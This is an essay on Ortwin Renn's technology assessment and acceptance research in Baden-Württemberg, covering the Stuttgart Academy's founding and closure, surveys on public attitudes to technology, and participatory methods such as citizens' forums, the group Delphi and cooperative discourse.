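# Ortwin Renn's technology assessment and acceptance research in Baden-Württemberg, and its application to artificial intelligence

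## The Stuttgart Academy, its successors and Renn's part in them

Ortwin Renn is a German sociologist of technology and risk. From 1993 to 2003 he sat on the board of the Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung in Baden-Württemberg (the Academy), an institute in Stuttgart that the state founded, governed and mostly paid for. The Academy worked on technology assessment (TA), the systematic study and evaluation of a technology's likely consequences, especially the unintended ones, to inform decisions about it. It opened in 1992 and closed at the end of 2003. Renn and some of his colleagues set up two smaller bodies in Stuttgart to carry on its work. They founded DIALOGIK, a non-profit company, during the Academy's last year, and a university research centre, now called ZIRIUS, in 2005.

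### Why governments wanted technology assessment

Technology assessment (TA) started in the United States in the late 1960s as a way of advising politicians. Joseph Coates, one of its best-known advocates, wanted it to cover a technology's effects on society "with special emphasis on the impacts that are unintended, indirect and delayed". Josef Bugl cites this definition in *TA-Kontexte* (2002), a volume of essays by Academy staff and associates. Bugl, an industrial manager who became a Christian Democratic member of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, came up with the idea of an academy for TA.

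Bugl uses the car to explain why TA is needed. When Carl Benz drove his three-wheeler onto the streets of Mannheim in July 1886, he wanted to replace the horse with an engine, and the authorities set only a few safety requirements. Nobody could foresee the effects of mass-produced cars. German regulation had followed the same pattern since Prussia's steam-boiler law of 1831. The state let a technology develop, then used permits, conditions and bans to correct whatever went wrong. Bugl thought modern technologies spread too fast and reached too far into daily life for this to be enough, and he wanted an early-warning system.

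The ministries could call on hundreds of experts, while few members of the Bundestag had the training to understand a complex technical system. Members could hold hearings, but Bugl says these were often a farce because each party invited experts who would back its position, and afterwards each party felt confirmed.

In 1981, while in opposition, Bugl moved that the Bundestag set up a commission of inquiry on TA. The governing majority refused because, he says, it feared the opposition would gain from it. After the government changed in 1982, the Social Democrats proposed the motion they had voted down, and Bugl's party rejected it. The Bundestag set up the commission in March 1985, with Bugl as chair. It tried out TA on three subjects, one of them expert systems, the AI programs of that decade. Then it proposed a permanent unit for parliament at DM 10 million a year. The federal industry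 association answered that technology assessment was "technology arrestment", and colleagues in Bugl's party called the report stupid green thinking.

The Bundestag settled for less and gave the job to its research committee, which could commission an outside institute to do the studies. The Deutscher Bundestag's handbook chapter *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (2025) traces that task to § 56a of parliament's rules of procedure. In 1990, a department of the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe became the first institute to take on the work.

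Nobody at the Academy expected TA to predict the future. *Diskursive TA*, Renn's own chapter in the same volume, divides the work into researching consequences and evaluating them. Science can do the research, but the criteria for evaluation have to come from a political process, because no scientific finding can determine how much possible harm a society should accept for how much possible benefit. Renn also names three limits on any assessment. Every technology has good and bad effects (solar power has environmental risks, and nuclear power has undeniable advantages). Many chains of cause and effect run side by side and strengthen or weaken each other. The future is also uncertain, so TA can at best describe possible consequences.

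### The design of the Academy

After Bonn rejected his plan, Bugl took it to Stuttgart. He first got the backing of the state's industry association, which was friendlier than the federal one. Lothar Späth, the state's prime minister, wanted an independent body to get scientists and the public talking again, in a state whose economy depended on engineering. In a 2002 speech, he recalled the 1970s and early 1980s as a time when politicians used expert reports as weapons and could hardly get a large technical project through.

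A first plan for an institute, drawn up alongside the expansion of the University of Ulm, failed in February 1989 because the people Späth had called together found it too academic. In April 1989 the state government asked a working group led by the philosopher Jürgen Mittelstraß, with Bugl as a member, for a new plan. The Mittelstraß commission based the Academy on scientific analysis, policy advice and discussion with social groups. The statute adopted this approach and required the Academy to research and evaluate the consequences of technology, and to start and coordinate public discussion about them. The government established the Academy as a foundation under public law on 24 June 1991, but work began in April 1992, so some accounts date it to 1991 and others to 1992.

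Renn lists four functions, which the Academy was to treat as equal and to join up in its projects:

- It collected and interpreted what experts knew about a technology and identified the gaps, partly with workshop methods of its own.
- It advised politicians, ministries and companies, with briefings and reports but also by running round tables and mediations.
- It brought in developers, users and affected people, among other ways through citizens' forums, in which randomly chosen lay people weigh options and make recommendations.
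- It passed on the results through the press, teacher training, exhibitions and its own publications.

The Academy's name for doing all this in structured discussion was discursive TA.

The Academy had a regional remit. Its staff produced energy scenarios for Baden-Württemberg and studied nitrate in the state's groundwater, traffic around the Feldberg, the shortage of recruits in the skilled trades and what internet trade might do for local firms. Artificial intelligence came up late and in passing, at a congress on biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI that the Academy and a state foundation held in July 2002. The congress did not amount to an assessment of AI. The roboticist Helge Ritter said there that the real challenge was to imitate a tennis player's serve, and that each single movement still took its own research project. Renn argued in general terms that all social groups should discuss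 new technologies.

### Renn's posts

The Academy's first head was Diethard Schade, a physicist who had led a research department on technology and society at the carmaker Daimler-Benz. He was spokesman of the board until 1999. Renn, who did not found the Academy, credits Schade with shaping most of its practice, including its regional focus.

Renn joined the board in 1993, after working at the Jülich research centre and at Clark University in Massachusetts. In 1994 he also took the chair in the sociology of technology and the environment at the University of Stuttgart. *Bürgerforen als Verfahren der Technikfolgenbewertung* (Wienhöfer, Carius and colleagues, 1996), a working paper on citizens' forums, lists him as an ordinary board member and the writer of the foreword. He succeeded Schade as head of the board in 1999. The Academy's press release *Ethiknetzwerk Baden-Württemberg* (April 2001)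 identifies him as spokesman of the board. In it, he criticises the federal government's plan for a national ethics council, arguing that ethics cannot be delegated to a committee. By 2002 his title was leading director. The change probably came with the amended statute that took effect on 30 June 2001, which provides for a leading director and a managing director.

The Academy had four research departments, each meant to have its own director. When Schade retired at the end of March 2002, Renn was the only director in post. He ran his own department and stood in as director of another.

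### The closure

In 2002 the Academy had 52 permanent posts and 13 externally funded ones. It spent €5.56 million, of which about €4.46 million came from the state, according to its last yearbook, *Jahrbuch 2002* (2003). Much of what is known about the closure comes from that yearbook and an open letter by the staff, both written by people whose institute was being closed.

The state's science ministry had asked the Science Council, which advises German governments on research policy, to evaluate the Academy. The reviewers visited in February 2002, and their chairman told the staff to expect a good result. In April some 500 guests celebrated the Academy's tenth anniversary. Peter Frankenberg, the science minister, promised to fill the empty directors' posts soon after the evaluation. The Science Council adopted its opinion in July. According to the Academy's summary, the Council rated most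 projects good to very good and supported the basic approach, but found too few articles in international journals, too many separate projects, and some that did not fit the Academy's core skills. It recommended reforms but not closure. The Academy complained that the reviewers had judged its research and given little weight to its work with politicians and the public, which the statute ranked equally with research.

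On 18 November 2002 the Academy's staff learned from the media that the state cabinet meant to close it. Two days later Frankenberg confirmed this to the board and said the reasons were exclusively financial.

The staff did not believe this. In their open letter, *Protest gegen die Schließung der TA-Akademie* (2002), they accepted that the state had to save money but suspected that the savings were a welcome opportunity to get rid of an independent and critical institute. They wrote that the Academy's leadership had offered cuts in late summer and received little response. They added that the vacant posts had been advertised in June 2001, but that the Academy had to withdraw the advertisement when the evaluation came up. The ministry had suggested that the Academy lacked a coherent plan after its directors left. The staff replied that the Academy's foundation board, which Frankenberg now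 chaired, had approved one in 2000.

They also answered the claim that 430 other institutions in the state did TA anyway. The number came from the Academy's own directory, which had deliberately included anyone with some connection to the subject, even engineering offices.

This last reply is convincing. The suspicion about motive is harder to judge, because the government's refusal of the offered savings is equally consistent with wanting the Academy gone and with wanting the whole €4.46 million. The staff also argued that avoiding one political mistake could pay for the Academy for years, but they neither named such a mistake nor estimated its cost.

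Whatever the motive, the statute made the closure easy. The Academy was legally a foundation, but its endowment was only DM 100,000, a little over €50,000, so it depended on the annual grant. Members of the state parliament and government held 11 of the 14 votes on the foundation board, and no decision with financial consequences could pass without the government's representatives. The science minister appointed the directors and set their pay. Frankenberg, who announced the closure, also chaired the board that confirmed it on 27 February 2003, and he declined to let that meeting discuss what might replace the Academy. More than 300 letters of protest from around the world made no difference. A TA body with a single funder can be independent in its findings and still have no say in whether it continues. The Bundestag's arrangement looked weaker, with no academy and no forums of its own, but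 it rests on parliament's rules, so no cabinet can end it to save money, and the institute that does the studies has other work.

Gerhard Fuchs, deputy head of the Academy's department on technology and work, asked in the title of a June 2003 article whether TA was now on the sidelines. Renn, Schweizer and Weimer-Jehle (2005) cite that article in *Zur Gründung des interdisziplinären Forschungsschwerpunkts „Risiko und Nachhaltige Technikentwicklung – ZIRN“* and describe the loss mainly as one of people. The Academy's staff, from theoretical physicists to philosophers, had learned over many projects to work across disciplines, and the closure split them up. Reports and methods survive on paper, but a group's practice of working together is lost when the group breaks up. Renn and the managing director, Ulrich Mack, wrote more bitterly in the yearbook that the know-how was being scattered to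 the winds.

### DIALOGIK, ZIRN and ZIRIUS

Before the Academy closed, Renn and his colleagues began trying to save its work. In June 2003 they founded DIALOGIK, a non-profit limited company for applied work on communication and public participation. ZIRN, an interdisciplinary research unit on risk and sustainable technology at the University of Stuttgart, followed in June 2005 to do the more basic research. Renn headed both. He and his colleagues report that the two organisations together had about 25 researchers in 2005, compared with some 70 people at the Academy in late 2002.

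The two bodies divided the Academy's work between them. DIALOGIK had no grant and worked entirely on projects for clients such as the European Commission, German ministries and foundations. One early project, with 33 partners, aimed to improve the regulation of food risks; another, for the Swiss power company AXPO, measured the social sustainability of different ways of generating electricity. ZIRN helped to develop social criteria for energy systems and studied obesity in young people as a risk that spreads through many parts of society. This arrangement freed them from the Academy's dependence on one government, but it also left nobody with a standing duty, or the money, to start a public discussion in Baden-Württemberg about a technology before a client asked for one.

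ZIRN became ZIRIUS (in English, the Stuttgart Research Center for Interdisciplinary Risk and Innovation Studies) in 2012. The International Risk Governance Council's profile *Prof. Ortwin Renn* lists Renn as its director. He left that post in 2016, when he became scientific director of the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies (IASS) in Potsdam on 1 February (IASS, 2016). The sociologist Cordula Kropp later succeeded him at ZIRIUS.

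Renn stayed in Potsdam until 31 December 2022, according to the RIFS page *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Ortwin Renn*. The institute took the name RIFS the next day. He continued the Stuttgart work. He co-leads TechnikRadar, a recurring survey of German attitudes to technology, and in March 2025 the University of Waterloo's *Member Highlight of the Affordable Energy for Humanity* (2025) described him as professor emeritus at Stuttgart and director of DIALOGIK. Agnes Lampke, one of the two people who run the company with him, was deputy head of administration at the Academy when it closed.

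## What it means for the public to accept a technology

### Acceptance, attitude and acceptability

People accept a technology when they buy it, use it, support it or at least put up with it, all of which an observer can see. A favourable attitude, by contrast, is an opinion people give when an interviewer asks for one, and it can be a poor guide to what they do. In *Wahrnehmung und Bewertung von Technik in Baden-Württemberg* (1998), Zwick and Renn's survey of the state's residents for the Academy, only 30% thought well of the mobile phone, yet within a few years nearly everyone in Germany had one. Renn reports in *Wie aufgeschlossen sind die Deutschen gegenüber der Technik?*, a review for the University of Stuttgart's research magazine, that oil refineries get more disapproval in polls than nuclear power does, but that there is no acceptance crisis over them.

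Tolerance is the weakest form of acceptance. Someone who tolerates a power station may dislike it but does nothing to stop it. Renn has not always counted this as acceptance. In *Technik in der gesellschaftlichen Auseinandersetzung*, which deals with the fights over nuclear power, airports and chemical works, he wanted the word to mean that people welcomed a change after consciously engaging with it, not that they passively endured what the authorities imposed. In the magazine review, he says neighbours of a large plant accept it if they tolerate it, even if they don't like it. This looser definition is easier to apply, but it includes people who have given up.

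Acceptability is a normative judgement. A technology is acceptable if it deserves acceptance, given its consequences and reasonable criteria. People may accept a technology that does not meet this standard. For example, residents of a town that badly needs jobs may tolerate a waste incinerator whose poorly filtered fumes make people ill, either because they do not know about the harm or because they fear losing the work. If the incinerator is clean, the region needs it and the town gets a fair return for housing it, the plant is acceptable by the criteria of health, need and fairness, but residents may still block the road because they do not believe the operator.

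Researchers have studied several different things under the name of acceptance. Petermann and Scherz (2005), in *TA und (Technik-)Akzeptanz (-forschung)*, describe some who collect opinions, others who measure how quickly and widely people adopt an innovation, and others who ask whether a technology deserves to be accepted. This last group treats current public approval as at most one consideration among several.

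### Three areas of technology

How people can refuse a technology depends on where they meet it. Renn therefore divides technology into three areas.

| Area | Who decides | What acceptance consists of | What people argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer and everyday products, such as fridges and computers | Buyers | Buying | Quality and liability |
| Technology at work | The firm | Active use by employees | Job losses, training, the pace of change, employees' say in decisions |
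| External technology, such as power stations, chemical works, waste incinerators and phone masts | Politicians and authorities, in interplay with business and public reaction | Toleration by neighbours | Interests, rights, jurisdiction, basic values |

Germans rarely object to technical products. According to Renn's review, only Luxembourgers own more technical devices per household. When a product fails, it is usually because people see little benefit in it. Zwick and Renn give the example of digital television, which was expensive and hard to sell in 1998.

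A firm's purchase of a machine does not mean that its staff accept it, since they may avoid or misuse it. Renn cites studies that found French firms introduced modern information technology earlier than German ones, but French employees took much longer to use it as intended.

External technology causes most of the conflict because people can't opt out of it by not buying it. Economies of scale also make it cheaper to build one large plant than many small ones, so the people who live near it bear a burden for everyone else. Renn quotes the social psychologist Röglin, who said that we love the products of industrial society but hate the way it makes them. Mobile telephony belongs to two areas, since the phone is a consumer product and the mast is external technology.

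Renn argues that effective protest in these conflicts depends less on majorities than on how many people are ready to act. His rule of thumb is that if more than 3% of the population become politically active, they can stop anything in a democracy. Until about 1986, he writes, nuclear power had as many extreme supporters as extreme opponents, but about 9% of the opponents were ready to act, compared with only 0.2% of the supporters. He gives no source for these figures, and the 3% rule looks too neat to be more than a rough guide, but the refineries support his general point.

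### The surveys in Baden-Württemberg

In 1996 the state government declared itself opposed to all hostility towards science and technology, which it saw as a danger to jobs. Industry associations complained that Germans were afraid of risk. On the advice of the state's research council, the science ministry asked the Academy to find out whether any of this was true. For the Academy's survey, the polling firm INRA telephoned a representative sample of residents between 4 May and 17 June 1998, about 1,550 people judging by the percentages in the report.

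Zwick and Renn found that approval varied widely between technologies. Solar energy came first, with 89% calling it good or very good, followed by a car that uses three litres of fuel per 100 kilometres (83%) and organ transplantation (67%). Multimedia applications (39%) and industrial robots (36%) were in the middle. Genetic engineering and nuclear power tied for last with 21% each, and only 15% among women.

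Respondents could also give reasons in their own words, and the Academy sorted 8,415 arguments about four of the technologies. Among those who gave reasons on nuclear power, 47% mentioned its dangers. The most common worry about robots was that they destroy jobs (67%). On genetic engineering, 32% feared misuse, such as the cloning of people, and only 14% thought the technology itself was uncontrollable. Safer equipment and procedures would at least address the main complaint about nuclear power, but they would do little for people who worry about how others will use the results of genetic engineering.

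Opinion on genetic engineering also depended heavily on which uses and conditions people were asked about. Some 78% wanted public money for its medical uses and 39% for its agricultural uses. When asked how they would vote in a referendum on more genetic engineering in farming, 4% were in favour without reservation, 58.4% were in favour only if the food was labelled, and 37.5% were against it in principle. With a labelling rule, a technology that a fifth of the public viewed favourably might therefore have won a vote. Twenty years later, Renn (2018) put opposition to its use in farming and food at more than 70% in *Gentechnik in der öffentlichen Wahrnehmung*, and said that this had been stable for years.

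The picture in the magazine review is similar. Renn ranks fields of technology there by how much people say they would pay towards them, from their income or in taxes. Alternative energy, health and environmental protection come first. Space travel, transport and waste technology are in the middle, and nuclear power, genetic engineering and mobile phone masts come last.

Germans have become less enthusiastic about technology. In *Akzeptanzforschung*, Renn recalls that in 1968 the Allensbach polling institute asked women in West Germany which profession their dream man should have, and nuclear physicist came first. Eleven years later, forester came first. Allensbach also asked whether modern technology is a blessing or a curse. In 1966, 78% chose blessing, 19% neither and 3% curse. When the Academy asked people in Baden-Württemberg the same question in May 1998, 50% chose blessing, 42% were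 undecided between the two and 8% chose curse. The comparison is loose because the first poll was national and the second covered one state, but most of the people who stopped calling technology a blessing seem to have become ambivalent rather than hostile.

These attitudes were also stable. During the fieldwork a scandal broke over Castor casks, the containers for transporting nuclear waste, and on 3 June a high-speed train crashed. The share of respondents who called technology a blessing fell from 50% to 47% and then 46%, but the change was not statistically significant.

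Zwick and Renn conclude that there is no general hostility to technology in the state, because not one respondent disapproved of all eight technologies they counted. This is a very easy test to pass. The politicians and industrialists who complained were worried about attitudes to reactors, gene laboratories and chemical plants, not solar panels. The survey partly supports their concern, since 60% of respondents felt some or great fear of nuclear power and 51% of genetic engineering. But it does refute the idea that these fears come from a dislike of technology as such. Renn adds that people elsewhere in northern Europe are just as sceptical about large technical systems, so the fears are not peculiarly German.

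The clearest result was that about 89% of respondents said political decisions on new technologies do not take enough account of citizens' opinions. When interviewers asked people to imagine a waste incinerator near their home, 77.5% opposed it. Of these opponents, 17.5% would do nothing and so would tolerate the plant. Most of the others would sign a petition or go to a meeting, half of all the opponents would join a citizens' group, and a third would go to court. Promising this to an interviewer takes no effort, so the numbers probably overstate how many would act. Even if only one in ten followed through, a real incinerator would still face a good deal of resistance.

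### What people judge when they judge a risk

Engineers commonly express a risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its extent. In the 1970s, American psychologists began to study how lay people judge risks, and Renn and Erwin Münch took up this work in a German text in 1981. *Back to the Roots* (Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025), a collection of early German writing on technology assessment, describes such research as the backbone of later work on acceptance and acceptability.

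Besides the size of a risk, people consider whether they take it voluntarily, whether they can control it themselves, and whether they are familiar with it, according to Renn (2018) in *Implications for Risk Governance*. A skier chooses the slope, steers and knows what a fall is like, whereas someone living next to a chemical works has no such choice, control or familiarity. The 1998 survey gives some support to the point about control. Respondents rated the risk to society higher than the risk to themselves for all five technologies in the comparison, and Zwick and Renn suggest that people believe they can avoid many dangers, for instance by not using a mobile phone. Respondents also saw considerable risks to themselves from nuclear power and genetic engineering.

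Fairness matters because the people who carry a risk are often not the ones who benefit, as when a large plant serves a whole region. Trust matters most where people cannot check a danger for themselves. In the slides for a lecture, *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung?* (2025), Renn describes "creeping dangers", which people cannot sense and which cause harm only after many years. People will weigh such a risk against its benefits if they trust the institutions in charge, but will otherwise insist on no risk at all. This is a problem for a government with little credibility. In 1998, 52% of respondents held politicians very responsible for protecting them from unreasonable risks from large plants, but under 20% found the state government credible on technology.

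Renn describes a different pattern for plants that could cause a catastrophe. An accident is very unlikely, but it could happen at any moment and would leave no time to react. It is the randomness that frightens people, so making an accident even less likely does not reassure them.

Renn regards risk perceptions as "indicators for individual and societal concerns" and thinks it is wrong to treat them as irrational, though experts can easily dismiss them as a failure to understand statistics. His best example is the genetically modified tomato that keeps longer. Many people feel uneasy about genetic engineering in general. They can hardly oppose it where it promises to cure cancer, so they direct their unease at the use with the least benefit, even if its risk is small. Renn says in his review that one need not approve of this, but that it follows a rational calculation. More proof that the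 tomato is safe doesn't address their complaint that nobody needs it.

Renn's own work shows a limit to this argument. In the 2025 lecture he says that Germans overestimate the danger from chemicals in food, crime and accidents at work, and underestimate the danger from pathogens. He also advertises his book *Das Risikoparadox*, which, according to its subtitle, explains why we fear the wrong things. He rightly treats these misjudgments as errors. This is consistent with the argument only if we separate what people care about from what they believe will happen. Residents who want a say over a nearby incinerator are not making a mistake, but they may well be wrong if they believe it will kill half the people on their street. Surveys that ask people how much risk they see in a technology mix these concerns and beliefs.

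### Whom does acceptance research serve?

The main objection to acceptance research is that it helps people who have already decided to introduce a technology and want to know how to get it past the public. The field's history gives grounds for this suspicion. According to Petermann and Scherz, it arose in the mid-1970s, when politicians and business leaders feared that public scepticism would endanger the expansion of nuclear power, and it grew largely because of politicians' interest. Torgersen (2005), in *Wozu Umfragen?*, observes that acceptance surveys play a considerable part in planning or justifying political decisions on technology. The Academy's 1998 survey fits this description, since a ministry commissioned it for a government that had already declared itself against hostility to technology.

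Renn replies that the research should instead find out what people are worried about and what future they want, and help to bring them into decisions on technology. In the magazine review he calls this a service that improves communication between the parts of society. In his foreword to the 1998 survey, he told the ministry that PR and information campaigns would not be enough, because the public lacked trust more than knowledge. The data support this. How well informed people felt was only weakly related to how large they thought the risks of a technology were (the correlations were below 0.2), so a campaign to inform them would probably not have made them less worried.

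The Academy would hardly have told its client that nine in ten citizens felt ignored if it had wanted to manufacture consent. That is good evidence against the charge that it was selling technology, but it does not fully answer the charge. Zwick and Renn recommend wider rights of participation, and one of their main reasons is that protest will otherwise make innovation slow and expensive. A minister could agree and still see participation as a cheaper way to build the same incinerator. The answer depends on whether the public can reject a project and have that decision count, which no survey can guarantee.

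Another objection, which Renn accepts, is that even an honest measurement of acceptance cannot show what is right. He writes that actual acceptance alone must not determine which technologies a society uses, and that neither short-term interests nor unfounded fears should override society's long-term benefit. He also holds that experts must not make political judgements that belong to elected bodies or to the people affected. This leaves open who decides which fears are unfounded.

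A telephone poll is a poor way to find out whether the public accepts a technology, because it rarely makes people weigh one goal against another. Zwick and Renn admit that their opening question, on political goals, let people give every goal high priority: 94.5% did so for fighting unemployment, 83% for fighting pollution and 64% for new technology. When a later question set the environment against the economy, 57% put the environment first, fewer than 5% put the economy first, and 39% still wanted both equally. To judge whether a technology is acceptable, people would have to learn the disadvantages of each choice, hear from those who would bear them, and give reasons that others can dispute.

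## How experts, interest groups and citizens assess a technology together

### The argument for discursive TA

Renn bases his case for discursive TA on four claims. Three concern the limits of any assessment, which he calls ambivalence, complexity and uncertainty. The fourth is that science cannot supply the criteria for weighing consequences. He concludes that the people who know about a technology, decide on it, use it or live with its effects should weigh its consequences together.

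Renn admits that his claim about ambivalence, that no technology is all good or all bad, sounds trivial, but he uses it to reject every rule that sorts technologies into morally justified and unjustified ones. This does not follow, because a nerve gas might have some good use and a state could still be right to ban it outright if no plausible benefit would make up for the harm. Most technologies, though, do require weighing benefits against harms, and Renn rightly includes the consequences of doing nothing.

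Complexity and uncertainty are reasons to doubt experts' forecasts, since even researchers who understood every chain of cause and effect would not know their combined effect. Lay people usually know less, so this doubt alone does not justify consulting them. Complexity and uncertainty matter here because they prevent a calculation from settling the question. Decision theory's rule is to multiply the desirability of each consequence by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. Renn gives three reasons why this rule gives no clear answer. People are unsure how much they want a given consequence, the consequences also fall on others with different values, and some people are more cautious than others. For example, if a technology has a 99% chance of a modest gain and a 1% chance of disaster, two people can accept both figures and still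 choose differently.

Most of the argument depends on the claim about criteria, which is also the hardest to dispute. Förster, Hörning and Weimer-Jehle illustrate it in *Wissen und Werten* with examples from energy policy. Research can answer by how much wind power could reduce emissions in Baden-Württemberg, but it can only inform a judgment about whether the dangers of radioactivity are worse than those of greenhouse gases. They add that technical experts sometimes try to answer both questions, and that this goes beyond their competence.

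Even so, the conclusion goes further than the four claims, because if the criteria have to come from a political process, an elected parliament could supply them without a citizens' forum. Renn answers this objection in his foreword to Wienhöfer and colleagues. He writes that politicians learn from an engineering firm's report what a decision will probably lead to, and from a citizens' report how the people affected would value those results. Both reports help prepare decisions but don't replace them. On this view, participation is a form of advice, and it is worth having only if politicians learn something from it that they would not learn from polls and lobbyists.

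### Three kinds of discussion

The Academy used different participants for different questions.

| Kind of discussion | Participants | Question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Scientists and other experts | What could happen, and how far apart are the well-founded estimates? | A range of estimates |
| Reflection | Politicians, officials, companies, interest groups | What are the options, and what speaks for and against each? | Options with their advantages and drawbacks, sometimes a settlement |
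| Design | Developers, users and affected people, including randomly chosen citizens | What should we do? | Recommendations |

Expert workshops and the group Delphi belong to the first kind, round tables and mediation to the second, and citizens' forums to the third. In 1996 Renn also used the term "design discourse" for a style of debate. He contrasted it with one style in which people compete to predict catastrophes and another in which they treat every risk as an opportunity and blame setbacks on enemies of technology.

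### The group Delphi

In an ordinary Delphi survey, experts fill in a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, without ever meeting. Renn credits the Academy's staff with developing a version in which the experts meet.

The organisers divide the experts into small groups, and each group agrees on answers to the same questions. Groups whose estimates differ from the rest explain their reasons to everyone. The experts then estimate again, over several rounds if necessary. For example, four groups might estimate how much heating energy a state could save through better insulation. Three say 20 to 25%, and one says 10% because it counted only houses whose owners were going to renovate anyway. The others may find this assumption more realistic and lower their estimates. If they don't, the final report can give both figures and explain the difference.

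This is a better basis for a decision than an average that hides the disagreement. But the experts lose the anonymity of the postal survey, and a junior researcher may give way to a famous professor sitting across the table. The range of estimates also depends on whom the organisers invite.

### The citizens' forum

The Academy adapted the planning cell, a procedure devised by Peter Dienel, for its citizens' forums. The staff invite people chosen at random from the residents' register. Groups of about 25 meet, usually for four working days, and receive an allowance. They hear experts, with speakers from both sides on disputed questions, and discuss the presentations in groups of three to five. The members of these small groups keep changing so that everybody talks to everybody and nobody can dominate. The organisers combine the results of all the forums into a citizens' report, which the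 participants can correct before politicians receive it.

Wienhöfer and colleagues say that a forum must take place before the political decision and must not be used to win acceptance for one already made. This is an important safeguard, but the organisers still set the agenda. In 1995 the Academy held eight forums on genetic engineering with 194 participants in Mannheim, Ulm and Weingarten/Ravensburg. The programme left little time to discuss whether to use the technology at all. The session on food dealt mainly with labelling and only briefly with whether the state should permit genetically modified food. That was a serious omission, since more than a third of respondents in the Academy's 1998 survey opposed more genetic engineering in farming on principle.

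Critics also say that forums are unrepresentative. The invitations go to a random sample, but only 4 to 5% of those invited take part. The University of Bielefeld evaluated a set of forums on waste in 1996 and questioned 126 participants. Of these, 36% had worked in a citizens' initiative and 43% had been on a demonstration. Only 55 said whether and how they had voted in that year's state election. Of those 55, 34% had voted for the Greens, compared with 8% of all eligible voters. The Christian Democrats had 11%, compared with 28%, and non-voters made up 13%, compared with 32%.

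Wienhöfer and colleagues reply that a forum, unlike a vote, depends on all the relevant arguments coming up, and that an inconsistent position fails however many people hold it. This is a good reply where people have made a mistake. But someone who cares more about low costs than about a forest is not being inconsistent, and the number of such people in the room does affect the result. Wienhöfer and colleagues also assume that the missing Christian Democrats and non-voters would have brought no arguments of their own. They concede that the composition of a forum may influence its result and leave it to politicians to take this into account.

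Open invitations produce a less balanced group. In 1998 the Academy tried an internet discussion based on its energy forums and advertised it through adult education centres and the local press. Beckmann and Wienhöfer (1999), in *Internetgestützter Diskurs*, report that 30 people took part and that nobody signed up in Stuttgart. Most of the 14 who returned usable questionnaires were men, and only one was under 35. Nine of the 14 said the discussion had largely met their expectations.

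Random selection is expensive. In a chart comparing its methods, the Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung in Baden-Württemberg rated the cost of a citizens' forum as high, of an expert workshop as medium and of a round table as low.

### The cooperative discourse

Renn and Thomas Webler combined these elements in a procedure called the cooperative discourse, which gives interest groups, experts and citizens separate tasks.

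The interest groups first say what matters to them. The organisers arrange each group's values as a value tree, in which a general value such as protecting the environment branches into more specific ones such as clean air and intact forests. They then merge the trees into one containing every group's values. The groups do not have to agree on how important each value is, so an industry association and an environmental group can approve the same tree.

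Next, the organisers turn the values into indicators, such as the area of forest that a project would destroy. Experts estimate how each option would perform on each indicator, using a group Delphi if they disagree, and this gives a performance profile for every option. In *Technikfolgenabschätzung von Energiesystemen*, Renn also wants the criteria to come before the estimates, although there he takes them from political decision-makers. Setting the criteria first means that experts have to investigate what other people care about, and not just what is easy to measure.

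Finally, randomly selected citizens weigh the options, much as lay judges do in a German court. The interest groups must consent to this, and they can follow the citizens' work through a coordinating committee and comment on the report.

The following table shows an invented example. A district must choose one of three sites for a waste plant. Experts have rated each site from 0 (worst) to 10 (best) on three criteria, and two groups of citizens have decided how much weight to give each criterion.

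| | Distance from homes | Forest preserved | Low transport costs | Total, group 1 | Total, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, group 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | | |
| Weight, group 2 | 20% | 30% | 50% | | |
| Site A | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Site B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Site C | 2 | 6 | 9 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

A site's total is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the weight of the criterion. For group 1, site A scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.3.

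The two groups accept the same facts but rank the sites in opposite order, because group 1 cares most about distance from homes and group 2 about costs. More research on the sites would not resolve their disagreement. If they averaged their weights, site B would win with 5.95, although it was neither group's first choice. The table can also show that a dispute does not matter. If some experts thought that site A deserved a 7 instead of a 4 for preserving forest, it would still come first for group 1 and last for group 2, so nobody would need to settle the argument before choosing a site.

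A drawback of adding up points is that a high rating on one criterion can make up for a terrible one on another. A resident who thinks nobody should build a waste plant next to a school, whatever the savings, cannot express this as a weight. The citizens would have to exclude such sites beforehand.

Facts and values are also harder to separate than the procedure suggests. If the organisers measure the effect on residents by the distance to the nearest house, they leave out the effect of lorries driving past houses further away. Renn writes in the 1996 foreword that researching consequences can be separated from evaluating them only to a limited extent.

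### The forums on energy supply

The Academy's largest trial of discursive TA in energy policy began in 1993. The federal government had decided to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25% between 1990 and 2005, and Baden-Württemberg had promised its support. Under Schade, the Academy examined whether the state could meet such a target and what choices it would have.

Förster and colleagues describe how the Academy recruited experts from 12 institutions in the state. Each technical option had its own specialist, and each main position in the energy debate had supporters among the experts or on the advisory board. The experts first wrote reports on how much each option could contribute. The project then produced four scenarios. One continued current trends and kept emissions roughly level. Another met the target mainly through efficient technology, and a third through ecological lifestyles with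 much less driving. The fourth was a compromise in which consumption stayed about the same and nuclear power stations closed at the end of their working lives.

In 1996 the Academy presented the scenarios to citizens. It wrote to about 6,000 randomly selected residents, and about 14% replied. 220 people, or 3.7% of those invited, attended forums in six towns. Many took holiday to attend, because the state had no law entitling them to educational leave.

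Each forum lasted from Tuesday to Friday. On the first day the participants worked out their own carbon dioxide emissions with a questionnaire. They then wrote questions for judging an energy system, using nine themes drawn from a group of philosophers and from a value tree built by interest groups. Over the next day and a half they heard twelve half-hour talks. Academy staff gave most of these, but on nuclear power and transport the participants heard two outside speakers with opposing views. On Thursday afternoon they assessed the scenarios. On Friday they designed their own "energy worlds" with a computer program that calculated the emissions. They could choose any measures as long as they reached the 25% cut.

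According to Wienhöfer and colleagues, no forum disputed the need to reduce emissions, and some participants thought the target too low. All but two of the small groups reached agreement when discussing individual measures, but many split when they assessed the scenarios, mostly over electricity and therefore over nuclear power. This question mattered a lot because nuclear power stations generated about 58% of the state's electricity in 1995, according to Schade and Weimer-Jehle (1999).

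For the last day, the organisers let participants group themselves by preferred scenario, partly so that the dispute would not block their work. The forums therefore recommended several energy scenarios, each with written reasons, instead of a single plan. Most were variations on the Academy's scenarios, but one group met the target while maintaining coal's share of electricity generation, which none of the Academy's scenarios that met the target had done.

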